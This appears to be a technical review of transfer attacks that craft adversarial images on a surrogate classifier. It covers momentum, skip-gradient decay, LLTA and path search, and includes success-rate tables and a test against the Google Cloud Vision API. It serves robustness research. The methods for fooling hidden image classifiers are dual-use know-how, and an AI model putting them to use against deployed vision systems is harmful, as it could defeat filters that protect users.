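# Modifying a Surrogate Model's Gradients to Make Adversarial Examples Transfer

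## How a transfer attack uses the surrogate's gradient

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The alteration, or perturbation, is typically too small for a person to notice. Attackers find it by computing how the model's error responds to each pixel, which requires the model's internal parameters, and many deployed classifiers keep those secret. But an example made for one model often fools another with a different architecture. Researchers call this property transferability, and a transfer attack relies on it: the attacker crafts the example on a model they hold, the surrogate model, and submits it to the hidden model they want to fool, the target model. (Papers also write "source" or "substitute" for the surrogate and "victim" for the target.)

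Plain transfer attacks often fail. One family of techniques improves them by altering the surrogate's gradient, or the surrogate that produces it. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) sorts more than a hundred transfer attacks into six categories. Its "model-related" category contains the attacks that modify a surrogate's forward or backward computation.

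### What the attacker knows

The attacker has full access to the surrogate, including its architecture, parameters and gradients. They get nothing from the target while crafting the example, not even a predicted label. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) adopted this condition because an earlier approach that trained a surrogate on the target's answers needed the target's full prediction confidences and a huge number of queries. Attacks that query the target usually succeed more often, but the queries take time and may expose the attacker.

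In experiments, the surrogate and target are usually trained on the same dataset, which gives the attacker an advantage. This dataset is most often ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the specific label the attacker chose. Success rates below are for untargeted attacks unless stated otherwise.

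### The update formulas

Let $f$ be the surrogate, $x$ the clean image, $y$ its true label and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The attacker looks for an image $x'$ that makes $L(f(x'), y)$ as large as possible without changing any pixel value of $x$ by more than the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$.

The simplest method takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

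$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

The formula follows from treating the loss as linear near $x$. A perturbation then changes the loss by the change in each pixel value times its gradient, summed over all pixel values. Each value can change by at most $\varepsilon$, so the loss increases most when every value moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so many invisible changes add up to a large effect on the output.

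The loss of a deep network is not linear over the whole budget, so later attacks take several small steps and recompute the gradient each time. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, proposed the iterative version, I-FGSM (also "basic iterative method"):

$$x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\big\}, \qquad x_0 = x$$

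Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the clipping operation keeps each pixel value within $\varepsilon$ of the original. A common setting is ten steps with $\alpha = \varepsilon/10$.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) a standard attack. PGD uses the same update with a projection onto the allowed region, which for a per-pixel budget is the same as clipping. In practice, PGD differs by starting from a random point inside the region or by taking steps larger than $\varepsilon$ divided by the number of steps.

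Dong and colleagues added momentum, which gives MI-FGSM:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(f(x_t), y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}$$

The vector $g$ accumulates past gradients. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values corrects for changes in scale from step to step. With $\mu = 0$ the method reduces to I-FGSM. Dong and colleagues got the best transfer near $\mu = 1$; at exactly 1, $g$ is the sum of all normalised gradients so far. Momentum acts on the gradient after the surrogate has computed it, so an attacker can combine momentum with any method that changes that computation. Wang and colleagues run model-related attacks on top of MI-FGSM by default.

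### Budgets and success rates

Papers write the budget $\varepsilon$ on two scales. Standard images store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and transfer experiments usually use a budget of 16 on that scale. Kurakin and colleagues stopped at 16 because people see such a perturbation as slight noise, if they notice it at all. Many implementations rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1, where the same budget is 16/255, or about 0.063. *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2020) mainly reports budgets of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1, or roughly 7.7, 12.8 and 25.5 out of 255.

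The success rate depends heavily on the budget, so a rate quoted without its budget means little. When Guo and colleagues ran plain I-FGSM on ResNet-50 and tested the images on Inception-v3, which has a different architecture, the success rate was 14.5% at a budget of 0.03, 27.8% at 0.05 and 51.2% at 0.1.

The transfer success rate is the percentage of adversarial examples that the target misclassifies, but papers differ on which examples to count. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports it two ways for a pair of Inception-v3 models that differed only in random initialisation and training order. The targeted attack iteratively perturbed each image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. Among examples that fooled the surrogate, 13% also fooled the target. Among all examples, the target's error rate was 32%, but Inception-v3 mislabels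 more than a fifth of ImageNet's validation images even without perturbation.

Most later papers avoid the problem by discarding images that the models misclassify before the attack, but they differ in which models they check. Dong and colleagues kept images that all seven of their models classified correctly, and Guo and colleagues kept those that every target classified correctly. In *Skip Connections Matter*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) checked only their surrogates, so some of their successes against other models may be images that the target already misclassified.

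### The gradient as a product of layers

All of these attacks depend on the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the image. Software computes it in two passes. The forward pass sends the image through the layers and stores the intermediate outputs $z_1, \dots, z_L$. The backward pass starts from the loss and multiplies by the derivative of one layer after another until it reaches the image:

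$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_L} \cdot \frac{\partial z_L}{\partial z_{L-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial z_2}{\partial z_1} \cdot \frac{\partial z_1}{\partial x}$$

Each factor is a matrix that records how a layer's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. If an attacker alters one factor, this may change every pixel's gradient and therefore the signs that the attack uses.

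Two kinds of factor matter most for what follows. One comes from residual blocks, the repeated units of ResNets. A residual block sends its input along two routes: through some learned layers $f_{i+1}$, the residual module, and around them along an identity path, the skip connection. It then adds the results, so that $z_{i+1} = z_i + f_{i+1}(z_i)$ and

$$\frac{\partial z_{i+1}}{\partial z_i} = 1 + \frac{\partial f_{i+1}}{\partial z_i}$$

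where 1 stands for the identity matrix. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, used this decomposition to explain why very deep ResNets are trainable: thanks to the 1, part of the gradient reaches the early layers without passing through any weights.

Wu and colleagues turned the same decomposition to attack. For three blocks in a row the gradient contains the product

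$$\left(1 + \frac{\partial f_3}{\partial z_2}\right)\left(1 + \frac{\partial f_2}{\partial z_1}\right)\left(1 + \frac{\partial f_1}{\partial z_0}\right)$$

Multiplying this out gives eight terms, one for each route back through the network. One route uses only the skip connections, another goes through all three modules, and the other six mix the two. Ordinary backpropagation adds all eight terms without reweighting them. The Skip Gradient Method (SGM) shrinks the contribution of routes through the modules.

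The "1 +" form is exact only when the skip connection passes its input on unchanged and no operation follows the addition. The original ResNet applies an activation after each addition, and a few of its blocks also resize the data on the skip path, so He and colleagues treat the formula as an approximation for those networks.

The other factor comes from the activation function ReLU, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Its derivative is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. In the backward pass a ReLU layer thus acts as a mask: it passes the gradient of active units unchanged and blocks the rest. For a plain network with weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_d$, a ReLU after each layer but the last, and final output $z$, the input gradient is

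$$\nabla_x L = W_1 M_1 W_2 M_2 \cdots M_{d-1} W_d \, \nabla_z L$$

where each $M_i$ is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones. Inside a residual block with two weight layers and a ReLU between them, both features appear together, and Guo and colleagues write the derivative as $1 + W_i M_i W_{i+1}$.

The mask depends on the image and the surrogate's weights. A unit whose input lies just below zero contributes nothing to the gradient, even if a slight change to the image would switch it on. In late layers the masks can be very sparse, so a few active units determine much of the attack's direction. Another network trained on the same photographs has different units and masks.

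### Why a stronger attack on the surrogate can transfer poorly

Suppose the attacker follows the signs of some vector $v$. For a small budget, the target's loss then changes by approximately

$$\varepsilon \; \nabla_x L_{\text{target}} \cdot \operatorname{sign}(v)$$

When $v$ is the surrogate's own gradient, the step is the best possible small step against the surrogate. How well it works against the target depends on how closely the two models' gradients agree, and they agree only weakly. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports cosines close to 0 between the gradient directions of different models, so for most images the directions are almost orthogonal. Weak agreement spread over 150,000 pixel values can still raise the target's loss noticeably, which would explain how transfer happens at all, but a better $v$ could raise it much more.

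Extra steps do not close the gap. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues at a budget of 16, ten-step PGD on ResNet-152 fooled that model 99.9% of the time and Inception-v3 only 26.6% of the time. Single-step FGSM had managed 71.5% and 25.7%. Nine more gradient computations bought 28 percentage points on the surrogate and less than one on the target. Other ImageNet experiments with the same budget and ten steps show a similar or worse return:

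| Surrogate → model tested | FGSM | I-FGSM or PGD | MI-FGSM | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 → itself | 72.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | Dong and colleagues |
| Inception-v3 → Inception-v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% | Dong and colleagues |
| ResNet-152 → itself | 71.5% | 99.9% | 99.8% | Wu and colleagues |
| ResNet-152 → Inception-v3 | 25.7% | 26.6% | 50.2% | Wu and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 → itself | 49.2% | 99.6% | 99.9% | Wang and colleagues |
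| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% | 37.4% | Wang and colleagues |

The usual explanation is that iterative attacks overfit to the surrogate. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that these attacks adapt to the specific parameters of one network, but did not test the idea. Dong and colleagues provided some evidence when they found that success against other models gradually fell as they raised the number of I-FGSM steps from one to ten. They argue that a greedy attack ends up in small regions of error specific to the surrogate, and that momentum helps it get past them by keeping successive steps pointing in more similar directions. They also mention that steadier steps may help by producing a larger total perturbation within the same per-pixel budget. Their experiments do not separate the two explanations.

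The surrogate's loss is also a poor guide to which perturbation to prefer. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points around the same image, using networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The resulting perturbations had nearly the same loss but were far apart, with angles close to 90 degrees between them. If ImageNet models behave the same way, an attacker can find many perturbations that are equally strong on the surrogate, but can't use its loss to predict which will transfer.

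In some settings, iteration improves transfer as well as strength on the surrogate. On CIFAR-10, with VGG-19 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 0.03, Guo and colleagues found that 100-step I-FGSM fooled a wide ResNet 64.3% of the time, compared with 39.5% for FGSM.

### Changing the backward pass, the forward pass or the weights

Some methods change only the backward pass. The surrogate computes its prediction and loss as usual, and the attacker then alters chosen factors in the gradient product. SGM does this to the residual modules, and linear backpropagation (LinBP) does it to the ReLU masks. These methods need no retraining and don't affect the surrogate's accuracy. But the resulting vector is no longer the true gradient of the surrogate's loss, and it need not be the gradient of any function. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*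 (2022) notes that LinBP's forward and backward computations "correspond to two different functions".

Other methods also change the forward pass by removing, replacing or randomly perturbing parts of the network before the attack runs. Ghost networks, for example, apply random dropout or scaling to a trained surrogate. The attacker then computes the true gradient of the modified network, which may classify badly. Guo and colleagues warn that a surrogate with poor predictions also has input gradients unlike those of the targets, which limits how much an attacker can change the network.

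An attacker can also change the surrogate's trained weights by fine-tuning or by adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples. The gradient is again the true gradient of a new model, but this approach requires training data and more computing time.

Guo and colleagues tested three variants of the same VGG-19. They first ignored the late ReLUs only in the backward pass, then deleted them from the network, and then fine-tuned the network without them. All three variants made I-FGSM examples transfer better to the other CIFAR-10 models than the ordinary gradient did.

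A deliberately incorrect surrogate gradient can work better on the target than the correct one, because $v$ does not have to be the surrogate's gradient. The expression for the target's loss contains only the target's gradient and the signs of $v$. The attacker cannot compute the target's gradient, so they have to judge a candidate direction by how well it transfers among models they already hold.

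## Weighting the gradient that flows through skip connections

In a residual network, the gradient can flow back through each block by two routes, the residual module or the skip connection. Wu and colleagues tested which route produces adversarial examples that transfer better, using ResNet-18 and 5,000 ImageNet images at a budget of 16. They chose one route at each of the last three residual blocks, ran I-FGSM with the resulting gradient, and tried the images on VGG19, which has no skip connections. Skipping the last two residual modules raised the success rate from 52.52% to 62.10%. Sending the gradient through all three modules gave the lowest success rate.

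Attacks succeed most often when the attacker reduces the modules' gradient without removing it entirely. In *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, the extended journal version of the same work, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) report that success falls if the gradient uses only skip connections. They attribute this to how little information about the input such a gradient contains.

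### The Skip Gradient Method

SGM sets that mixture with a single number. It multiplies the gradient by a decay factor $\gamma$, greater than 0 and at most 1, each time the gradient passes back through a residual module. It leaves the skip connections alone. If $J_i$ stands for the derivative of module $i$, the product for three blocks becomes

$$(1+\gamma J_3)(1+\gamma J_2)(1+\gamma J_1) = 1 + \gamma\,(J_1+J_2+J_3) + \gamma^2 (J_3J_2+J_3J_1+J_2J_1) + \gamma^3 J_3J_2J_1$$

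These are the same eight paths as in the ordinary gradient, but a path that crosses $k$ modules now has weight $\gamma^k$. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the skip-only path keeps its full weight, while the path through all three modules keeps an eighth. The weight depends only on how many modules a path crosses, not on their positions in the network.

The change takes a line or two of code. Fang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Learn Transferable Attack*, write the modified block as

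$$z_{i+1} = z_i + \gamma f_{i+1}(z_i) + C, \qquad C = (1-\gamma) f_{i+1}(z_i)$$

and treat $C$ as a constant in the backward pass. The block's output is exactly what it was before, and the extra computing cost is close to zero. The decay also makes the gradient smaller overall, but that has no effect on the attack, which uses only the gradient's signs. What matters is the weight of some paths relative to others.

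ResNet-50 has 16 residual blocks and therefore $2^{16}$, or 65,536, gradient paths. Suppose that every module derivative had unit size, so that a path's contribution depended only on its weight. At each block, the skip connection would have weight 1 and the module would have weight $\gamma$, so the module's share would be $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$. Over $L$ blocks, the average path would cross $L\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ modules. For $L = 16$, that is 8 modules at $\gamma = 1$, about 5.3 at $\gamma = 0.5$ and about 2.7 at $\gamma = 0.2$. Lowering $\gamma$ from 1 to 0.2 would raise the skip-only path's share of the total weight from 1/65,536 to about 5%. Real module derivatives are matrices of different sizes that can reinforce or cancel each other, so these figures only illustrate the direction and rough scale of the change.

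SGM also works on DenseNets, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its section. A DenseNet concatenates features instead of adding them, but its gradient splits similarly, with one part going straight back to the earlier features and another going through the layer.

### Results on ordinarily trained targets

Wu and colleagues crafted examples on eight surrogates (five ResNets and three DenseNets), using 5,000 randomly chosen ImageNet validation images that all eight classified correctly. They used a budget of 16 and ten steps of size 2, and ran the experiment five times with different random seeds. The table gives success rates for the best surrogate of each family, with $\gamma = 0.2$ for ResNet-152 and $\gamma = 0.5$ for DenseNet-201.

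| Target | ResNet-152, PGD | ResNet-152, SGM | DenseNet-201, PGD | DenseNet-201, SGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 45.0% | 79.9% | 57.6% | 82.7% |
| ResNet-152 | (surrogate) | (surrogate) | 59.8% | 86.7% |
| DenseNet-201 | 51.5% | 81.6% | (surrogate) | (surrogate) |
| SENet-154 | 29.4% | 61.8% | 39.8% | 72.0% |
| Inception-v3 | 26.6% | 57.2% | 36.0% | 65.5% |
| Inception-v4 | 21.0% | 48.6% | 31.8% | 58.8% |
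| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 19.1% | 45.4% | 25.9% | 55.0% |

Every gain is between 25 and 35 percentage points, with standard deviations below one point over the five runs. Success on the surrogate itself hardly changed. On ResNet-152, it fell from 99.91% to 99.87%.

Plain PGD is a weak baseline, however. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the strongest alternative to SGM was input diversity, which randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient. SGM beat it by 5.9 points on VGG19 but by only 1.4 on Inception-v4 and 2.0 on Inception-ResNet-v2.

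Attackers can combine SGM with both momentum and input diversity. With DenseNet-201 as the surrogate, momentum alone fooled Inception-v3 59.6% of the time, and adding SGM raised this to 81.5%. Momentum and input diversity together reached 76.7%, and adding SGM raised this to 85.7%. On VGG19, adding SGM to the other two methods produced a smaller gain, from 87.2% to 93.0%, because the success rate was already closer to 100%.

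Most of SGM's benefit depends on taking several steps. In a single-step attack from ResNet-152 to Inception-v3, the decay raised success only from 25.7% to 29.4%. It also raised success against the surrogate itself, from 71.5% to 76.9%. This can happen because the true gradient is the best direction only for a small step, and the step of 16 used here is large. When Wu and colleagues varied the budget $\varepsilon$, the decay stopped helping on the surrogate below about 2.

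SGM also helps with targeted attacks. Wang, Mo and colleagues added it to an attack that raises the surrogate's raw score for the chosen class over 300 steps. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, VGG19 assigned 60.0% of the examples to that class, up from 38.1% without SGM.

### Adversarially trained targets

Wu and colleagues also attacked three Inception-type models trained on adversarial examples made with other networks, doubling the number of steps to 20. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, PGD succeeded 12.5% of the time against the easiest of the three and SGM 31.6%. Against the hardest, PGD succeeded 7.0% of the time and SGM 20.0%. SGM more than doubled the success rate in both cases, but most attacks still failed.

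The translation-invariant attack, another existing method, did better on its own. It was designed for adversarially trained targets, and it smooths the surrogate's gradient with a fixed kernel, which is roughly equivalent to averaging over slightly shifted copies of the image. From ResNet-152 it reached 45.4% on the easiest target, and adding SGM raised this to 52.6%. Crafting the examples on ResNet-34, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201 together raised it further to 87.7%, so the number of surrogates mattered far more here than the decay did.

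SGM's benefit varies across later defences. Wang, Mo and colleagues found that adding SGM to PGD raised the success rate only from 21.3% to 22.4% against a ResNet-50 trained with a fast form of adversarial training. Against a defence that removes noise from the image before classification, the rate rose from 11.8% to 29.5%. A better mixture of paths seems to help a perturbation remain effective after denoising, but does little against a target trained to resist small perturbations.

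### Choosing the decay factor

The attacker has to choose $\gamma$ without testing it on the target. Wu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 1.0 and found that the value with the highest success rate depended on the surrogate but hardly at all on the target. An attacker can therefore tune $\gamma$ against another model they have access to and use the same value against the target. With DenseNet-201 as the surrogate, for example, tuning against VGG19 gives $\gamma = 0.5$, which is also the best value against SENet-154.

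ResNets need stronger decay than DenseNets. Transfer from ResNets kept improving as $\gamma$ fell to 0.2, while transfer from DenseNets was best at about 0.5 and got worse below that. Wu and colleagues argue that decay shifts the attack towards low-level features, such as edges and textures, which different networks share. Too much decay, however, discards high-level information about the image's class. A ResNet has far fewer skip connections than a DenseNet, so they think its modules need a heavier penalty to give the skip gradients enough weight. They offer this explanation for the tuning curves but did not test it separately.

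The choice of $\gamma$ substantially affects how well SGM transfers. From ResNet-152 to Inception-v3, SGM succeeded 44.8% of the time at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 57.2% at $\gamma = 0.2$. Wang, Mo and colleagues used 0.6 in all their main experiments as a compromise between architectures, although they also found that about 0.2 was best for ResNet-50. Their gains with that surrogate are accordingly smaller, with success rates rising from 43.5% to 56.8% on VGG19 and from 13.7% to 27.0% on Inception-v4. A comparison that runs SGM on a ResNet at 0.5 or 0.6 probably understates how well the method can perform.

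Wang, Mo and colleagues examined how the decay affects the perturbation by mapping the pixels to which DenseNet-121 was most sensitive. As $\gamma$ fell, the highlighted regions spread from small patches to larger parts of the image. They then measured ResNet-50's confidence in the true class of four such images after the attack. For one image, it fell from 41% at $\gamma = 1$ to 0.4% at $\gamma = 0.7$. But four hand-picked images are weak evidence, and lower confidence on the target shows only that the attack transferred better, not that broader features were the cause. Wang, Mo and colleagues also prove, for a two-dimensional toy model, that some $\gamma$ below 1 points the attack more directly away from the training data.

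### Do more skip connections mean more transfer?

Wu and colleagues make the stronger claim that the more skip connections a network has, the better its adversarial examples transfer. They support this mainly by comparing all eight surrogates against Inception-v3 with $\gamma$ fixed at 0.5.

| Surrogate | Residual blocks or dense layers | PGD | SGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 23.2% | 28.9% |
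| ResNet-34 | 16 | 24.4% | 43.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 16 | 22.8% | 36.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 33 | 23.0% | 38.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 50 | 26.6% | 44.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 58 | 30.7% | 57.4% |
| DenseNet-169 | 82 | 30.9% | 60.5% |
| DenseNet-201 | 98 | 36.0% | 65.5% |

Within each group of similar networks, SGM's success rate rises with the number of skip connections, and DenseNets do better than ResNets. The sizes of the differences fit the claim less well. ResNet-34 has the same number of blocks as the deeper ResNet-50, but its success rate is almost seven points higher. ResNet-50 and larger ResNets use a three-layer "bottleneck" block instead of ResNet-34's two-layer block. Going from 16 blocks in ResNet-50 to 33 in ResNet-101 adds less than two points.

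With the ordinary gradient, the pattern nearly disappears among ResNets, whose success rates all lie between 22.8% and 26.6%. It reverses against VGG19, where Wu and colleagues found that the success of every method without SGM dropped significantly as the ResNet surrogate grew from 18 layers to 152. They suspect this is because attacks transfer better between similar networks, so shallow surrogates suit VGG19, which is shallow, and deeper ones suit deep targets such as SENet-154. If so, depth could also explain the Inception-v3 results. All these surrogates were ready-made networks that differ in depth, block design and accuracy as well as in their connections. A cleaner test would train the same network with more or fewer skip connections and hold the rest fixed.

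The evidence is much stronger for the narrower claim that an attacker can exploit a surrogate's skip connections by reweighting the gradient that flows through them, and that this works well on surrogates with many skip connections.

### Networks without skip connections

Skip connections may not be necessary, because SGM favours short paths and many networks without skip connections also have paths of different lengths. In a typical block of Inception-v3, four branches process the same input in parallel. One has a single convolutional layer, one has a pooling operation and a convolutional layer, and the other two have two and three convolutional layers in a row.

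Wang, Mo and colleagues extended SGM to such blocks by applying the decay once for every layer with learned weights. If $P_1, \dots, P_4$ are the branches in the order above, the block's derivative becomes

$$\gamma\,\frac{\partial P_1}{\partial z} + \gamma\,\frac{\partial P_2}{\partial z} + \gamma^2\,\frac{\partial P_3}{\partial z} + \gamma^3\,\frac{\partial P_4}{\partial z}$$

Pooling has no learned weights and adds no decay. All four terms share one factor of $\gamma$, which drops out when the attack takes the sign of the gradient, so the formula effectively weights the branches 1, 1, $\gamma$ and $\gamma^2$. At $\gamma = 0.6$, this reduces the longest branch's weight relative to the shortest to 36% of its original value. The same rule applies to vision transformers, which have a skip connection around each attention and feed-forward layer.

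To check that long branches were the right ones to suppress, they removed one branch's gradient at a time and attacked VGG19. Removing the branch with three convolutional layers worked best, at 35.3%. They also report that applying the decay at every layer, rather than once per branch, was critical for stronger transfer.

The 2026 revision of their paper gives these success rates for ten-step PGD with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, a budget of 16 and $\gamma = 0.6$:

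| Target | PGD | PGD with path-length decay |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 29.7% | 45.4% |
| VGG19 | 28.1% | 41.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 13.8% | 20.8% |
| DenseNet-201 | 14.1% | 21.4% |
| SENet-154 | 11.8% | 20.1% |
| Inception-v4 | 29.6% | 44.9% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 26.2% | 40.8% |

The decay helps against every target, but Inception-v3 is still not a good surrogate for ResNets and DenseNets. It improves a stronger attack much more. A recent method that applies a different random transformation to each part of the image fooled Inception-v4 38.3% of the time without the decay and 74.3% with it.

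Inception-v3 works best with a $\gamma$ of about 0.6, well above the value for ResNet-50. Wang, Mo and colleagues suggest that stronger decay may make the gradient vanish, because the decay applies to every path through the network. But shrinking the gradient uniformly doesn't change its signs, so that alone should not weaken the attack. More likely, stronger decay weakens the attack because it removes the longer branches from the sum, along with whatever they contribute to recognising the object.

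Automated architecture search produces networks with more irregular wiring. In one of these, P-DARTS, the decay was applied at every ReLU, without tracing each path. An attack that masks random blocks of the image then fooled VGG19 31.9% of the time, up from 22.6%.

### Learning a weight for each block

SGM uses one $\gamma$ for all blocks, images and steps, but the derivation doesn't require this. Each block can have its own factor $\gamma_i$, though good values are hard to find without access to the target model.

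Learning to Learn Transferable Attack (LLTA), the method of Fang and colleagues, looks for new factors at every step of the attack:

1. It sets all factors to 0.5 and adjusts them to make the norm of the input gradient smaller. It does this by sampling five random changes to the factors, moving towards those that shrink the norm most, and repeating the process five times.
2. It creates 30 "tasks". Each pairs a randomly resized and padded copy of the image with a randomly altered copy of the factors, in which every $\gamma_i$ has moved by up to 0.5 in either direction.
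3. It computes the average gradient over a sample from 20 of the tasks, takes a temporary step of the full budget, and computes the gradient on the other 10 tasks from there. It repeats this five times.
4. It adds the average gradients from both groups and updates the real image by a small step along the signs of the sum.

The third step comes from meta-learning, where a model is trained on some tasks so that it will do well on others. The hope is that a perturbation that transfers from one group of altered surrogates to another will also transfer to a hidden model. The random alteration resembles that of ghost networks but affects only the backward pass.

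The reasoning behind the first step is less convincing. Fang and colleagues want the surrogate to behave more linearly, and they bound its departure from linearity by

$$|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^{\top}\nabla\ell(x)| \;\le\; |\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)| + |\delta^{\top}\nabla\ell(x)|$$

A smaller gradient makes the second term on the right smaller. But the decay factors change only the backward pass, leaving the loss $\ell$ and its true gradient unchanged, so they don't make the surrogate more linear. If an attacker kept reducing the norm without limit, the search might well approach the skip-only gradient, which transfers poorly. LLTA may avoid this because it starts at 0.5 and makes only five adjustments.

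LLTA still gets good results. On 1,000 images from a 2017 attack competition, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a perturbation budget of 16 and ten steps, its average success rate was 86.7% over eleven ordinarily trained targets, compared with 77.2% for SGM and 55.6% for plain I-FGSM. On four adversarially trained targets, LLTA averaged 46.2% and SGM 28.6%. LLTA includes input diversity, which gives it a slight advantage in this comparison, but without it LLTA still reached 84.3% on the ordinarily trained targets.

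Fang and colleagues also removed the other components one at a time. Using randomly altered factors of 0.5, without the adjustment, lowered the average by 6.3 points. Keeping the adjusted factors but dropping the random alteration lowered it by 15.6 points, leaving LLTA at 71.1%, below plain SGM. Varying the factors evidently contributes more to the improvement than choosing them well. Meta-learning also contributes more, since the average fell to 74.4% without it. Separate factors help somewhat, with the full method scoring 83.4% with one shared factor, 84.8% with four, and 86.6% with one for each residual layer. LLTA did poorly on ResNet-18, which allows only four factors, compared with twelve on ResNet-50.

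With the settings above, each LLTA step needs at least 80 gradient computations, while each SGM step needs one. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that LLTA is too slow for online use. They did not give SGM the same amount of computation, for example by averaging its gradient over many random copies of the image, so some of the gap between the methods may come from LLTA's extra computation rather than its design.

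One test used a deployed system, the Google Cloud Vision API. The API received 100 images crafted on ResNet-50, and an attack counted as successful if the original top label disappeared from the labels it returned. LLTA succeeded on 42 images, LinBP on 37 and SGM on 22. LLTA and LinBP differ by only five images, but SGM's success rate is well below its average on academic models.

### Searching for the weights with a second model

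Xu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Backpropagation Path Search On Adversarial Transferability*, choose weights by testing transfer directly instead of using a small gradient as an indirect goal. Their method, PAS, tries many sets of weights and keeps the set whose examples best fool a validation model, a second model that the attacker holds. SGM tunes a single number, $\gamma$, in the same way.

PAS also has more paths to weight, because it creates artificial skip connections inside ordinary convolutional layers. A convolution is linear in its kernel, the small grid of weights that it slides over the image. One can therefore split a kernel $k$ into a fixed part $I$ and a remainder $k - I$, run both, and add the results without changing the output. Xu and colleagues choose an $I$ that simply adds up the input channels at each position. They then treat that part as the skip connection and the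 remainder as the residual module:

$$f(z;k) = f(z;I) + \gamma_i\, f(z;k-I) + C$$

As in SGM, $C$ supplies the missing $(1-\gamma_i)$ share of the output but passes no gradient back. The search covers these artificial connections, the real ones, and linear paths around ReLUs.

For each surrogate, PAS runs 2,000 trials. A trial sets the weights $\Gamma = \{\gamma_i\}$, crafts single-step examples from $N = 256$ images on the surrogate $f_{s,\Gamma}$, and scores the weights by the share that the validation model $f_m$ misclassifies:

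$$s(\Gamma) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big\{ f_m\big(x_j + \varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\nabla_{x_j} L(f_{s,\Gamma}(x_j), y_j)\big) \ne y_j \Big\}$$

Bayesian optimisation uses the scores so far to predict which weights may do better, and proposes the next set. A single-step attack has a lower success rate than a ten-step one, but PAS only needs to rank the sets of weights. Xu and colleagues found that 200 to 300 images were usually enough to distinguish two sets whose success rates differed by five percentage points. The whole search takes about 20 times as much computation as a ten-step attack on 1,000 images, but the attacker runs it only once per surrogate and can then reuse the weights on any number of images.

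With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and VGG19 as the validation model, PAS fooled Inception-v3 83.8% of the time and Inception-ResNet-v2 77.2%, compared with 53.2% and 43.3% for SGM. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and an adversarially trained Inception-v3 as the target, the success rates were 72.8% for PAS, 50.6% for LLTA and 30.4% for SGM. Xu and colleagues copied the rival methods' numbers from earlier papers whose settings differ in part, so the exact margins are uncertain, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain gaps of 20 points or more.

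PAS uses a second model for validation. Attacking both models directly did much worse than PAS. Examples crafted on ResNet-152 and VGG19 together had a success rate on Inception-v3 of 27.6% with the simplest way of combining the models and 43.5% with a more refined one. PAS can also work without a second model. When ResNet-50 served as both surrogate and validation model, the average success rate over all targets was 80.4%, compared with 83.9% when VGG19 was the validation model and 88.2% when DenseNet-121 was.

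Restricting the search shows where the improvement comes from. These are average success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

| Weights | Ordinarily trained targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 33.3% | 20.3% |
| Search over real skip connections only | 57.4% | 23.8% |
| Search over artificial skip connections only | 76.2% | 38.3% |
| Search over all paths | 90.4% | 66.6% |

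The second row is the closest to SGM with a separate, carefully chosen factor for each block. Its 23.8% is no better than the 25.8% that SGM with one shared factor averaged on three adversarially trained models in the same paper. An elaborate search over the weights of a ResNet's existing skip connections therefore seems to gain little over a single well-chosen $\gamma$. PAS leads because it adds paths and uses a search to combine them. The search is needed because random weights do badly.

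The weights found by the search vary widely between layers. The last layers usually get very small weights, which agrees with the ResNet-18 experiment, where skipping the last two modules helped most. In the middle of the network, the weights rise and fall without a clear pattern, but Xu and colleagues never saw several neighbouring layers all with weights close to zero.

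## Backpropagating through ReLU as if it were linear

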